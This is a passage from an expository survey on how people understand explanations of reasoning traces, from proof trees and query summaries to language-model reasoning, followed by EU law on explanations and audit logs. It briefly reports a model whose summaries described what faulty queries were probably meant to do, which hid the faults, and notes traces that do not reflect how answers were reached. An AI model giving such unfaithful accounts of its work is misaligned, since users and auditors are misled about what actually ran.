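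Figures from planning software give some idea of the size of the problem. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a system that explains why a program chose one plan rather than another. The model received the reasons in one of two forms. One was an irreducible infeasible set, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, though they could if any one were removed. The other was a graph of reasons. The explanations' average completeness was:

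| Application | Constraint set only | Graph of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DPP, a planning application | 64% | 84% |
| Project scheduling | 69% | 85% |

The model could write complete explanations from the constraint set alone when there were fewer than five reasons, so its explanation of a proof as short as EGTech's would probably be complete. The graph helped with longer proofs, but it also made the explanations longer, and they were still incomplete on average.

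Models also tend to choose the wrong steps to mention. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave nine language models verified proofs about cells, recipes and drone flights. The proofs averaged between 17 and 25 inferences, and the longest had 75. Each model had to pick out the key steps, summarise the reasoning, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

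Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, on a scale from 0 (the conclusion itself) to 1 (the deepest level of the proof). The steps that two graduate students chose averaged about 0.4 and came from all over the proof. Most of the models had a strong bias toward steps close to the conclusion. In Mara's case, this would be like telling her that she gets the allowance because she is resident and earns under the limit, without mentioning the €1,200 that the network read from her payslip, which is the part she could most easily correct.

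Five people then rated texts from four of the models and from the students. The students' summaries scored 4.80 for both coverage and faithfulness, while Mistral-3.2-24B's scored 4.63 for coverage but only 3.86 for faithfulness. A text can mention nearly everything and still misreport some of it. The models were mostly small, and none was a leading model in 2026, so the gap may now be narrower.

Giving the models more input did not always improve their messages. Jobanputra and colleagues had two of the models write short messages from either the full proof or only a minimal premise set, and seven experts compared the results. For drones, the experts preferred the message based on the proof in 82.5% of cases. The proof contained the idea of a crash risk, whereas the premises contained a rock's coordinates and a speed. For biology, the experts preferred the message based on the premises in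 45% of cases and the one based on the proof in 17.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. The biology premises named a specific cancer, which later steps of the proof replaced with a general category.

### Three ways to simplify a surveillance trace

A system can also offer the same explanation at several levels of detail. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, built one for Consensus, a reasoner that detects events such as illegal fishing from ships' movements and written reports. Their program turns a proof trace into a graph of facts, rules and conclusions, then simplifies it in up to three stages:

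| Stage | What the program removes |
|---|---|
| Flatten Logic | Steps that only join facts with "and", or repeat a fact the system was told |
| Flatten Rules | The rules that connect facts to conclusions |
| Filter Knowledge | Background facts, such as the locations of ports and the boundaries of fishing zones |

Each stage produces a simpler level, and the program puts every level into ordinary language. Blom and colleagues want readers to reach the same conclusion from any level. After the third stage, only readers who already know the background can do so. Someone who doesn't know where a protected zone begins can't tell from a ship's position that it was fishing illegally.

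They tested the levels with 123 people recruited online, keeping the answers of 111, and with five people who had worked in defence. Participants saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and rated each for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the more detailed version scored significantly higher on all five ratings. The threshold for significance was 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05.

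The first stage seems safe, since participants' ratings of its output and of the full trace did not differ significantly, and 65% said that the full trace added no information. The second stage removed information that people wanted. One expert noted that "illegal fishing activities", as technically defined, need not involve any fish, so the conclusion made little sense without the rule.

Participants' opinions of the third stage depended on which fact was removed. They saw no need to be told that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, but one found the humidity level useful for understanding a prediction of thunderstorm asthma. A program that filters by type of knowledge would treat both facts as background. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people liked and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a better decision.

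### Ninety queries and their summaries

The trace is sometimes short but in a language the user can't read. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a question into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, and then explains the query in English. In one example, a user asks who wrote "graphclust" and gets no result. The explanation shows that the query looked for a publication with that name. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, and the corrected query finds its author.

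Verbalisation is useful here because it lets the user catch a translation mistake that the database could not detect. It works only if the explanation describes the query that actually ran. To test this, Pusch and colleagues wrote 90 queries about films and put faults in 75 of them. Some reversed a relationship, so that a film acted in a person. Others used a nonsensical relationship, such as an actor eating a film, or set contradictory conditions, such as a release date both before and after 2020. Each model had to explain the query step by step, summarise it in a sentence and point out any faults.

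| Model | Correct summaries (of 90) | Faults noticed (of 75) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 77% | 88% | 7% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 73% | 89% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 67% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 85% | 33% |

The most common error was leaving out a year. For example, a query for films released after 2000 might be summarised as "finds actors and the films they acted in". Missing years accounted for more than four-fifths of the DeepSeek reasoner's wrong summaries and over half of those from o1-preview and o3-mini. Pusch and colleagues also scored the summaries more leniently, accepting a missing year if the step-by-step explanation included it. By that standard, queries with more links were no longer significantly harder to summarise. Much of the missing information had survived the translation into English and was lost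 when the model shortened the explanation to one sentence.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an incorrect summary of every query that contained a reversed relationship. It may have described what the query was probably meant to do, which would hide the fault from a user who reads only the summary. The instructions also told the models to look for reversed relationships and badly formed names, which is help they might not get in practice. The instructions did not mention queries that left out a node's type and gave the node a misleading name, and only Claude detected this fault in more than half of the cases.

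The benchmark is small, and one of its designers scored all the answers by hand. With only 15 correct queries, the differences in false alarms were not statistically significant. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of error to look for than to how often current models make them.

### Matching sentences to steps

Developers can check a text by requiring every sentence to cite a step in the trace. A program can then find steps that no sentence cites (omissions) and sentences that cite no step (additions), and compare the names and numbers in the text with those in the trace. These checks would reject the invented text about EGTech because it omits the purchase price and describes it as low, which no step does.

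*Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (2025) uses a stricter version for testing models. Its problems come from logic programs in which each statement has a known set of sentences expressing it, so software can match a written proof to the deductions. Ordinary explanations are harder to match because a writer can phrase a step in many ways.

A text can also pass such a check and still mislead. Suppose Mara receives this letter:

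> You qualify because you live in Northfield (R1). You also earn less than €1,500 a month (R2).

Both sentences cite real steps, and no step is missing. But the first sentence suggests that residence is enough, and the second reads like an extra detail, so Mara could take a better-paid job and expect to keep the allowance. The proof tree joined the two conditions with "and", but the letter changed the order and the connecting words, so it no longer makes clear that both conditions are required.

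Borgwardt lists inconsistent outputs and hallucinations as problems with putting proofs into words. Borgwardt also shows a warning that a model wrote for a drone pilot about a risk of internal damage from a high temperature. The model added, "This is likely because the drone is flying." This could mean that flying makes the drone hot, or that the risk exists only during flight. In a proof, the position of the fact that the drone is flying would show which conclusion it supports. A check that only looks for a matching fact would accept either reading.

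A more ambitious check translates the text back into logic and uses a theorem prover to test whether the conclusion follows. This could catch a missing "and", but Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, warn that the translation can lose or distort meaning. The translation may also correct errors in the text. Using information about how benefits usually work, a model could treat both conditions in Mara's letter as necessary and produce the correct formula. The check would then pass a letter that had misled her.

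Rerunning the trace does not test the text either. *VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans a financial investigation and Vadalog carries out the inferences. In the paper's example, a bank's exposures to two companies equal 14.375% and 16.375% of its capital, each below the limit of 25%. The system then finds that one fund controls both companies, which brings the total to 30.75%. It records every tool call and rule as a program, which an auditor can rerun on the original data to get the same results without the language model. If the written answer had left out the fund, the program would still return 30.75%, and the auditor would find the omission only by comparing the answer with the program.

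### Writing the words and keeping them current

Most of the work on templates comes at the start. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) notes that earlier systems needed experts to write new templates for each subject. This is manageable for a town with thirty rules, but *Rule2Text* (2025) points out that programs typically extract thousands of rules from a large knowledge graph, often with labels that mean little to an outsider. AnyBURL mined 15,458 patterns from the Wikidata extract described earlier. At an assumed five minutes per template, writing one for each pattern would take nearly 1,300 hours, or about 32 weeks of full-time work. Nobody seems to have published data on how long people actually take to write or maintain templates.

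Templates also have to be updated when rules change, and like the canned text in early expert systems, they can fall out of date without anybody noticing. A simple precaution is to store a copy of the rule with each template and block the template when the copy no longer matches the current rule. A person still has to rewrite the sentence, but the block identifies which one needs rewriting.

In *A Wiki for Business Rules in Open Vocabulary, Executable English* (2011), people write rules as English sentences with marked gaps. The engine runs these sentences directly and reuses them in its explanations, so there is no second version and changing a rule also changes its explanation. Some of the sentences are still hard to read, such as "some-paper is related by fact#:title to some-title". People can write additional rules that put a more readable step before the technical one, but they then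 have to maintain those rules as well.

A language model can read the new rule and write a new sentence itself, so people have to check sentences instead of writing them. Pusch and colleagues scored 450 explanations by hand to test five models on 90 queries, though they don't report how long it took. A developer who changes the model or its instructions has to repeat at least some of this checking, because the new version may make different mistakes with the same trace.

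Testing a text on readers seems fairly cheap. Blom and colleagues paid their 123 online participants $14 an hour for sessions of up to half an hour, or at most about $860 in total, not counting fees or the researchers' time. The five defence experts would probably have been harder to replace.

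## What people understand from traces

Tests on readers are cheap, but their value depends on what they measure. Blom and colleagues asked whether people like an explanation. Researchers can also test whether people can follow it, use it to predict what the system would do in a new case, or use it to catch the system's errors.

Mara's proof tree shows how some of these outcomes can occur without others. She may like the tree because it is short and the result is in her favour. She has followed it if she can explain in her own words why she qualifies. If she can also work out that a pay rise to €1,600 would end her allowance, she can use the tree to predict results. A caseworker catches an error if she notices that the tree lists Mara's income as €1,200 while the payslip shows €4,200. Somebody could like the tree and follow every line without thinking to check the payslip.

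### Rules that students could not find alone

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn from examples. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rule to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that researchers should judge comprehensibility in this way, by checking whether people can use a learned hypothesis correctly.

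In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues applied Michie's highest standard in a study of 43 students at the University of Osnabrück with a good background in logic. The students read about an invented chemistry and had to work out when a relation called "exothermic" holds. The relation had the same structure as "grandparent", but with unfamiliar labels. A program called Metagol had learned four correct rules for it from a few examples.

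Twenty-two students studied the examples, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, similar test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, saw the rules, and took only the second test.

Thirteen students wrote down a rule, and one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues excluded that student from the scores. The remaining 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The excluded student got full marks on both tests, but including that student would raise the first average to only about 2.0. Practice could explain part of the rise, but probably not much of it, because the students who had done the unrelated task averaged 4.33 without any practice.

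The low starting score is harder to interpret. If the test had the same form as the one in the paper's other experiment, five of its seven questions asked whether the relation held for a given pair, and guessing on those would earn 2.5 points on average. Students in the other experiment could answer "don't know", and many students here may have done the same, so part of the gain could come from students being more willing to answer. But the rules did help, because the score of 5.24 with them is far above the score expected from guessing.

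This is good evidence that people can predict new cases from learned rules, but weaker evidence about traces, because the students saw all four rules. A proof tree for a single pair would have shown just one of them, and a student who had seen only that tree would have got some of the new cases wrong.

A later paper with almost the same title, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which cases to ask about.

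### Names matter more than length

In their other experiment, Muggleton and colleagues looked at what makes rules easy to use. They showed 78 students the definitions of four family relations and asked seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw meaningless labels such as "q1". The definitions also came in two forms, with or without an extra concept equivalent to "parent":

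```
Without the extra concept
p(X, Y)   <-  father(X, Z) AND father(Z, Y)
p(X, Y)   <-  father(X, Z) AND mother(Z, Y)
p(X, Y)   <-  mother(X, Z) AND father(Z, Y)
p(X, Y)   <-  mother(X, Z) AND mother(Z, Y)

With the extra concept
p(X, Y)   <-  p1(X, Z) AND p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  <-  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  <-  mother(X, Y)
```

Both versions define "grandparent". The extra concept reduces the rules for "great-grandparent" from eight to three, but it had only a marginal effect (p = 0.09), and only among students who had meaningless labels and had not yet had to name the relation. Familiar words in the rules did help.

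Students found "ancestor" the hardest relation. It has only four rules, but two of them refer back to the relation itself. Under one, X is an ancestor of Y if X is the father of some Z who is an ancestor of Y, and the other is the same for mothers. Only 32 of the 78 students could name the relation. They averaged 5.75 out of 7 on its questions, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Knowing the name may help a student answer the questions, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that working through the questions may also help a student find the name.

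These results agree with the comparison of proofs made by forgetting, where size was also a poor guide to difficulty. They also show a risk when a neural network supplies the symbols. Readers use familiar names to skip most of the work of reading a rule, so if the network outputs "red light" when the input shows pedestrians, they quickly reach the wrong meaning.

### A correct explanation that made people worse

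The explanations in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) were closer to traces, because each one applied learned rules to a particular position in a game. The game was noughts and crosses, disguised so that people would not simply play from experience. In the disguised version, players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

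Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on other positions, then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which a program had derived from its learned rules and the researchers had adjusted by hand. For example, to win in two moves, a player should create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still empty. The opponent can block only one pair at a time.

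Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 with middling scores at the start, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The effect depended on how far ahead a player had to look:

| Positions the player could win in | Rules needed | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No significant difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Better choices (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | 7 | Worse choices (p = 0.005) |

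People who read correct explanations of three-move wins chose worse moves than people who had only practised. Ai and colleagues think these readers learned only part of the strategy. Something similar could happen to Mara if she read a long proof tree and remembered only half its conditions.

To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose two limits. An explanation is no help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, which is the case when a player only has to spot a winning move. And it does harm if the rules are too complex to learn. They measure complexity by the number of different sets of rules that a learner would have to search through:

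```
number of sets = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)

m = 4   patterns that a rule can follow
p = 2   basic concepts (making a move, counting pairs)
j = 2   conditions in a rule, at most
n       number of rules

n = 2:   4^2 × 2^6    = 1,024
n = 4:   4^4 × 2^12   = 1,048,576
n = 7:   4^7 × 2^21   = about 34 billion
```

They put the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe afterwards. The seven rules for a three-move win far exceed both limits. But these limits come from the same experiment as the harm they are supposed to explain, so they need testing with new people and a new game.

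The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. With three kinds of position, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.017. The result for three moves meets that threshold, but the result for two moves does not. Neither effect appeared reliably elsewhere. The results for the student group were not significant, and only nine students remained in that analysis, two of whom had received no explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates, school pupils and online workers, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

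Some participants were also asked to describe the strategy behind their moves. For two-move wins, only two of the 37 descriptions from online participants who had seen explanations were complete and unambiguous, compared with one of 33 from those who had not. The explanations may therefore have improved people's moves without enabling many of them to say why a move was good. Participants were more likely to be asked about moves they had got wrong or hesitated over, so these counts probably understate what they understood.

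### Proofs as trees and as text

*In the Eye of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, compares how well people understood formal description logic proofs drawn as trees with how well they understood the same kind of proof translated into text. Readers' own estimates of their experience with logic made no significant difference, so the researchers later used a test to measure logical ability and see whether it influenced which formats people preferred and which they understood best.

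In the studies reported in *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues also varied proof length, formula shape, and whether readers could interact with the proofs. They found no evidence for their main hypothesis. In a 2026 summary of the group's work, Borgwardt reports that people preferred shorter, tree-shaped, interactive proofs, though preferences were subjective. In this summary, only scores on ICAR16, a short intelligence test, predicted performance.

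Drawing a proof as a tree is therefore a reasonable way to please readers, but it may not help them understand more. The link with test scores also suggests that results may depend on who takes part. Muggleton and colleagues tested students with a good background in logic, and a town that tried out its proof trees on similar people would probably overestimate how well its claimants could follow them. Borgwardt concludes that formal explanations are mainly useful for experts, and lists explaining description logics to laypeople as future work.

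### Traces that language models write

Researchers have run similar experiments on the reasoning that language models write before they answer. This reasoning is a useful comparison because readers have many of the same difficulties with it. However, it does not record the steps of a symbolic component, and the model's answer may not depend on it.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared both kinds directly. Their questions were about events that overlap in time, such as which other employer a man had while he worked at a certain university. One group of 25 people read the traces of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Other groups of 25 read summaries of those traces, explanations that a model wrote afterwards, or traces that a program had assembled by rule. The program's traces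 had only two steps: they named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact. Participants rated what they read on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The program's traces were the easiest to follow by people's own account, though not the best on every measure. Readers of the summaries were less frustrated, and readers of the summaries and later explanations both reported less effort. (The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings could not be 4.84, so they are probably averages.)

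Length may explain much of the difference, since a two-step trace is easier to read than several pages. The experiment also measured only participants' opinions. They gave the program's traces 4.84 for consistency with the facts supplied. The paper counts this as faithfulness, but readers can judge only whether a trace matches the text, not whether it produced the answer.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), by the same researchers, seems to describe the same reader experiment. Both papers report four groups of 25 participants from the same recruitment site, with the same questions and types of trace. R1's average rating is also nearly identical, at 3.39 in this paper and 3.396 in the other. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence about readers.

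In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri and colleagues trained small language models to write traces like the program's before answering, and checked each step. Correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of the test problems. Models could also answer correctly after a wrong trace. One model, trained on deliberately wrong traces, cited a man's job at an air force college in 1959 as the relevant fact for a question about 1965, then named the right employer. A language model can therefore write a trace in the clearest format and still give a wrong answer, whereas a program that computed its answer from the quoted fact could not produce this mismatch.

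The largest experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), measured both what people did and what they thought. In it, 559 people solved ten reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a language model. They saw either the model's answer alone, its full trace followed by the answer, or the answer with a summary of the trace. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

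People who saw summaries of the traces trusted the model more and enjoyed using it more, but solved the problems no better than people who saw only answers. Full traces lowered performance when they came from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with very wordy output. All groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. This overestimation was linked to how much people enjoyed the interaction rather than how much they trusted the model. Fernandes and colleagues think this fits the idea that people mistake ease of reading for understanding, and they suggest that software should ask people for their own reasoning first.

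Better presentation can help people understand a long trace. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses a second language model to divide a trace into labelled phases and summarise each one. Readers see the phases as nested boxes or as a timeline, and can open any of them to read the original text. In an experiment, 18 people each used both displays and the raw text. They described the model's strategy more accurately with the displays than with the raw text, and felt it took less effort.

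However, readers of the displays rely on the second model's labels and summaries. Four experts who tried early versions all started with the overview and opened only selected parts, so they could easily miss a mistake that a summary had left out. Felder and colleagues also make no claim about whether the traces match what happens inside the model, so their finding that readers understood the text better does not show that readers understood the system better.

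### Where the results agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments comes from their measuring different things:

| Experiment | What people read | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Muggleton and colleagues | Learned rules | Predicting new cases |
| Ai and colleagues | Learned rules applied to positions | Choosing moves in new positions; describing the strategy |
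| Saribatur and colleagues | Full or abstracted explanations | Predicting new cases; confidence |
| Dresden group | Formal proofs | Liking; following |
| Blom and colleagues | Simplified proof traces | Liking and other ratings |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Traces from a model or a program | Ratings of ease and quality |
| Felder and colleagues | A model's traces | Following; perceived effort |
| Fernandes and colleagues | A model's answers and traces | Solving problems with help; liking and trust |

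Felder and colleagues found that summaries and structure helped, while Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries did not. Both findings can be right, because knowing how a model approached a problem does not necessarily help a person solve it.

The Dresden group's readers preferred short proofs, while Blom and colleagues' participants often preferred the more detailed version. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a short proof can still contain everything needed to reach the conclusion, whereas Blom and colleagues' simplified versions left out rules and facts that readers wanted.

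Studies disagree about whether learned rules help people. Muggleton and colleagues found a large gain, while Ai and colleagues found a small gain, a loss, and several trials with no clear effect. Memory may partly explain the difference. In the experiment on family relations, the rules appeared again beside at least the first question, and if the chemistry test did the same, its students could look up what they needed. Players of the island game had to recall the strategy and plan several moves ahead. If memory does matter, a caseworker with a rule on her screen would benefit more from it than a claimant who read it once in a letter, though no experiment here compares the two situations.

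The most consistent result is that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring performance. Summaries made people trust a language model more without helping them, and in the experiment on abstraction, clustered explanations improved accuracy without making people significantly more confident. Lv and colleagues and Raman and colleagues collected ratings of knowledge-graph paths, but these call for the same caution because nobody tested whether the paths helped people make decisions.

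Most of these experiments were small. Apart from the one with 559 people, usually 15 to 45 people read each kind of explanation, and many were students or paid online workers. The tasks were games, family trees, invented sciences and puzzles, and nobody had money or health at stake. A claimant might read a trace about her own income far more carefully, or be too anxious to take it in.

### Catching the system's errors

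None of these experiments appears to report how often readers caught the system's mistakes, though catching them is what a caseworker or auditor most needs to do. The problem-solving scores in *Explaining Too Much?* are the closest measure, because a person who accepts a wrong answer from the model loses a mark. But the scores also depend on how well people solve the problems themselves.

Being able to predict a system's decisions does not mean a reader can catch its errors. If a clerk has typed the wrong income limit, a reader who learns the rule perfectly will predict every decision correctly, including the wrong ones, and would get a perfect score on a test like Metagol's. To see the mistake, she has to compare the trace with the town regulation. The evidence of a misread payslip is also outside the trace.

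The experts who annotated agents' logs for TRAIL and Who&When looked for errors, but their judgements became the reference answers, so there is no independent count of the errors they missed. There is also no comparison with people who didn't have the logs.

A town could fairly easily test whether traces help caseworkers catch errors. It could give caseworkers 100 past claims, ten of them with planted faults such as a misread income or an outdated limit, and show the traces to only half of the caseworkers. Everyone would have the payslips and the regulation. The town should count the correct decisions that caseworkers reject as well as the faults they catch, because somebody who rejects every claim catches all ten. It should also record how long they take. Caseworkers who spend time reading traces instead of checking payslips might catch fewer errors than those without traces.

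## What courts and auditors ask of a trace

European law treats the readers of a trace differently, and a record that suits one reader may be useless to another. A caseworker who doubts a trace can check the payslip, but a claimant may have only the letter refusing her claim, and an auditor who arrives two years later has only what the town stored.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company replied that anything it had not already disclosed was a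 trade secret.

In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand the score. The information it sent her showed that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had already told her enough.

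CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. An auditor would ask for roughly the same information. The judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

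### Short, and true of the actual decision

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor "the detailed description of all the steps" satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An account of equal weighting may sound plausible, but if the operator received a different result, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how that result came about. The explanation must also be concise, so the company can't just send CK a long log. The Court objected to descriptions that are too long and difficult. Mara's proof tree has only five lines, so it might still be acceptable if the town put it into plain English.

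The explanation is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. For credit scores like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A town with a rule engine can find this by changing a fact and running the rules again. A resident who earns €1,600 would learn that she needed to earn less than €1,500. If she also lived outside Northfield, changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal, so the town would have to try changing both.

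The Court also cites official guidelines under which companies should explain "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on". The "or" lets Northfield state the €1,500 limit without giving the council's reasons for it. A refused claimant could then argue that the town had got her income wrong, but she would have little basis for challenging the limit itself. An explanation can therefore meet the duty without the kind of rationale Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

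### Who can check the explanation

The Austrian judges worried that a company could give a false explanation without anyone knowing. The CJEU did not adopt their expert's list as a minimum. It pointed out that people already have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct. That right would let CK find a wrong address, but not a false account of how the company had used it.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot fix the outcome of this weighing in advance. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment,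 calls this a first step and notes that consumers still cannot get the weightings directly.

This arrangement requires a short explanation for CK and a record complete enough for the authority to check that explanation. If the company did not keep such a record, the authority would have to trust the explanation, much as CK does.

### Separate duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers these readers in separate articles. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit or eligibility for public benefits.

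| Article | Who it serves | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mainly regulators and others who monitor the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| 13 | Deployers | The system must be clear enough for them to interpret its output, and come with instructions | The same dates |
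| 86 | People affected by a decision | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* explains that Article 12 logs let regulators verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose and the law. Article 12 does not require the logs to be readable by claimants. Article 13 would help Northfield's caseworkers, for instance by letting them know how often the network misreads payslips, but it does not entitle Mara to this information.

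Article 86 is closer to CK's right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a system's output, but it applies only to certain high-risk systems, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The dates in the table follow *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment the EU adopted partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

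If this reading is right, people can already demand explanations under Article 86, more than a year before providers have to build in the logs that would support those explanations. A deployer could argue that the postponed rules include those that define high-risk systems, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. A court may have to settle this.

Some symbolic systems fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people. Northfield's rule engine would probably be excluded if clerks typed in every income, but the system uses a neural network to read payslips, which probably brings it within the Act. The GDPR can apply whether or not the Act does. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, includes a clause that leaves the GDPR intact, with limited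 exceptions.

### Completeness and tampering

An auditor needs to know whether a record is complete and whether anyone has changed it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that standards could require unalterable logs for functions that affect safety, with synchronised clocks, identity management and a way to detect tampering. For systems that call tools, the logs should include each tool, its parameters and its output. The transcripts that METR examined had missing times and altered commands, so they would have failed such a standard.

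One common way to detect tampering is to give each log entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it, so an auditor who has kept a copy of the latest code can tell that the log was altered. This method detects only changes made after the system writes an entry. If the system misreads an income and logs the wrong figure, the codes won't reveal the error, so an auditor would still benefit from marks that separate estimates from guaranteed steps.

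A long trace is less of a problem for an auditor than for a claimant, because the auditor can search half a million entries with a program. She can also check whether some rules were followed without understanding the work. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* explains that in drug manufacturing, the person who investigates a fault must not be the one who approves the remedy. An auditor can check this just by comparing two names.

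The log has to include those names, but it is less certain to do so when software agents do the work. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes an American security standard which requires that people can trace an action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". An entry that named only the agent would not show which official had given it the task.

### Kroll's wider traceability

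Even a perfect log of Mara's claim would begin with rules that somebody had already written. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) draws a broader idea of traceability from AI principles and policy documents around the world. It requires records of how a system worked and of how and why people created it, so that others can understand why it behaves as it does. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports that Kroll's conditions include an open design process and reproducibility, and that he recommends structured logs among other tools. Kroll also identifies gaps between these requirements and the tools developers have.

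By this standard, Mara's log would be one document in a much larger file. The file might also contain the council's decision to set the limit at €1,500, the legal power it relied on, the version of R1 in use that day, the name of whoever approved it, and the results of tests on the payslip network. Someone investigating a complaint could then trace an error beyond the rule to the people who adopted it.

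Reproducibility means the town can run the case again and get the same result. For a rule engine, this is simple if the town has kept the old rules and data. A neural network's results can be harder to reproduce exactly, so *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes fixing the version and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for a baseline test. Testers would then measure how much the results vary under realistic changes.

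Records alone also do little to create accountability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* treats accountability as requiring identifiable people, a way to question them, and possible consequences for their actions. Even a complete file may change nothing if nobody at Northfield has to answer an auditor's questions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why these wider records matter. From 2015, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while receiving payments, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes.

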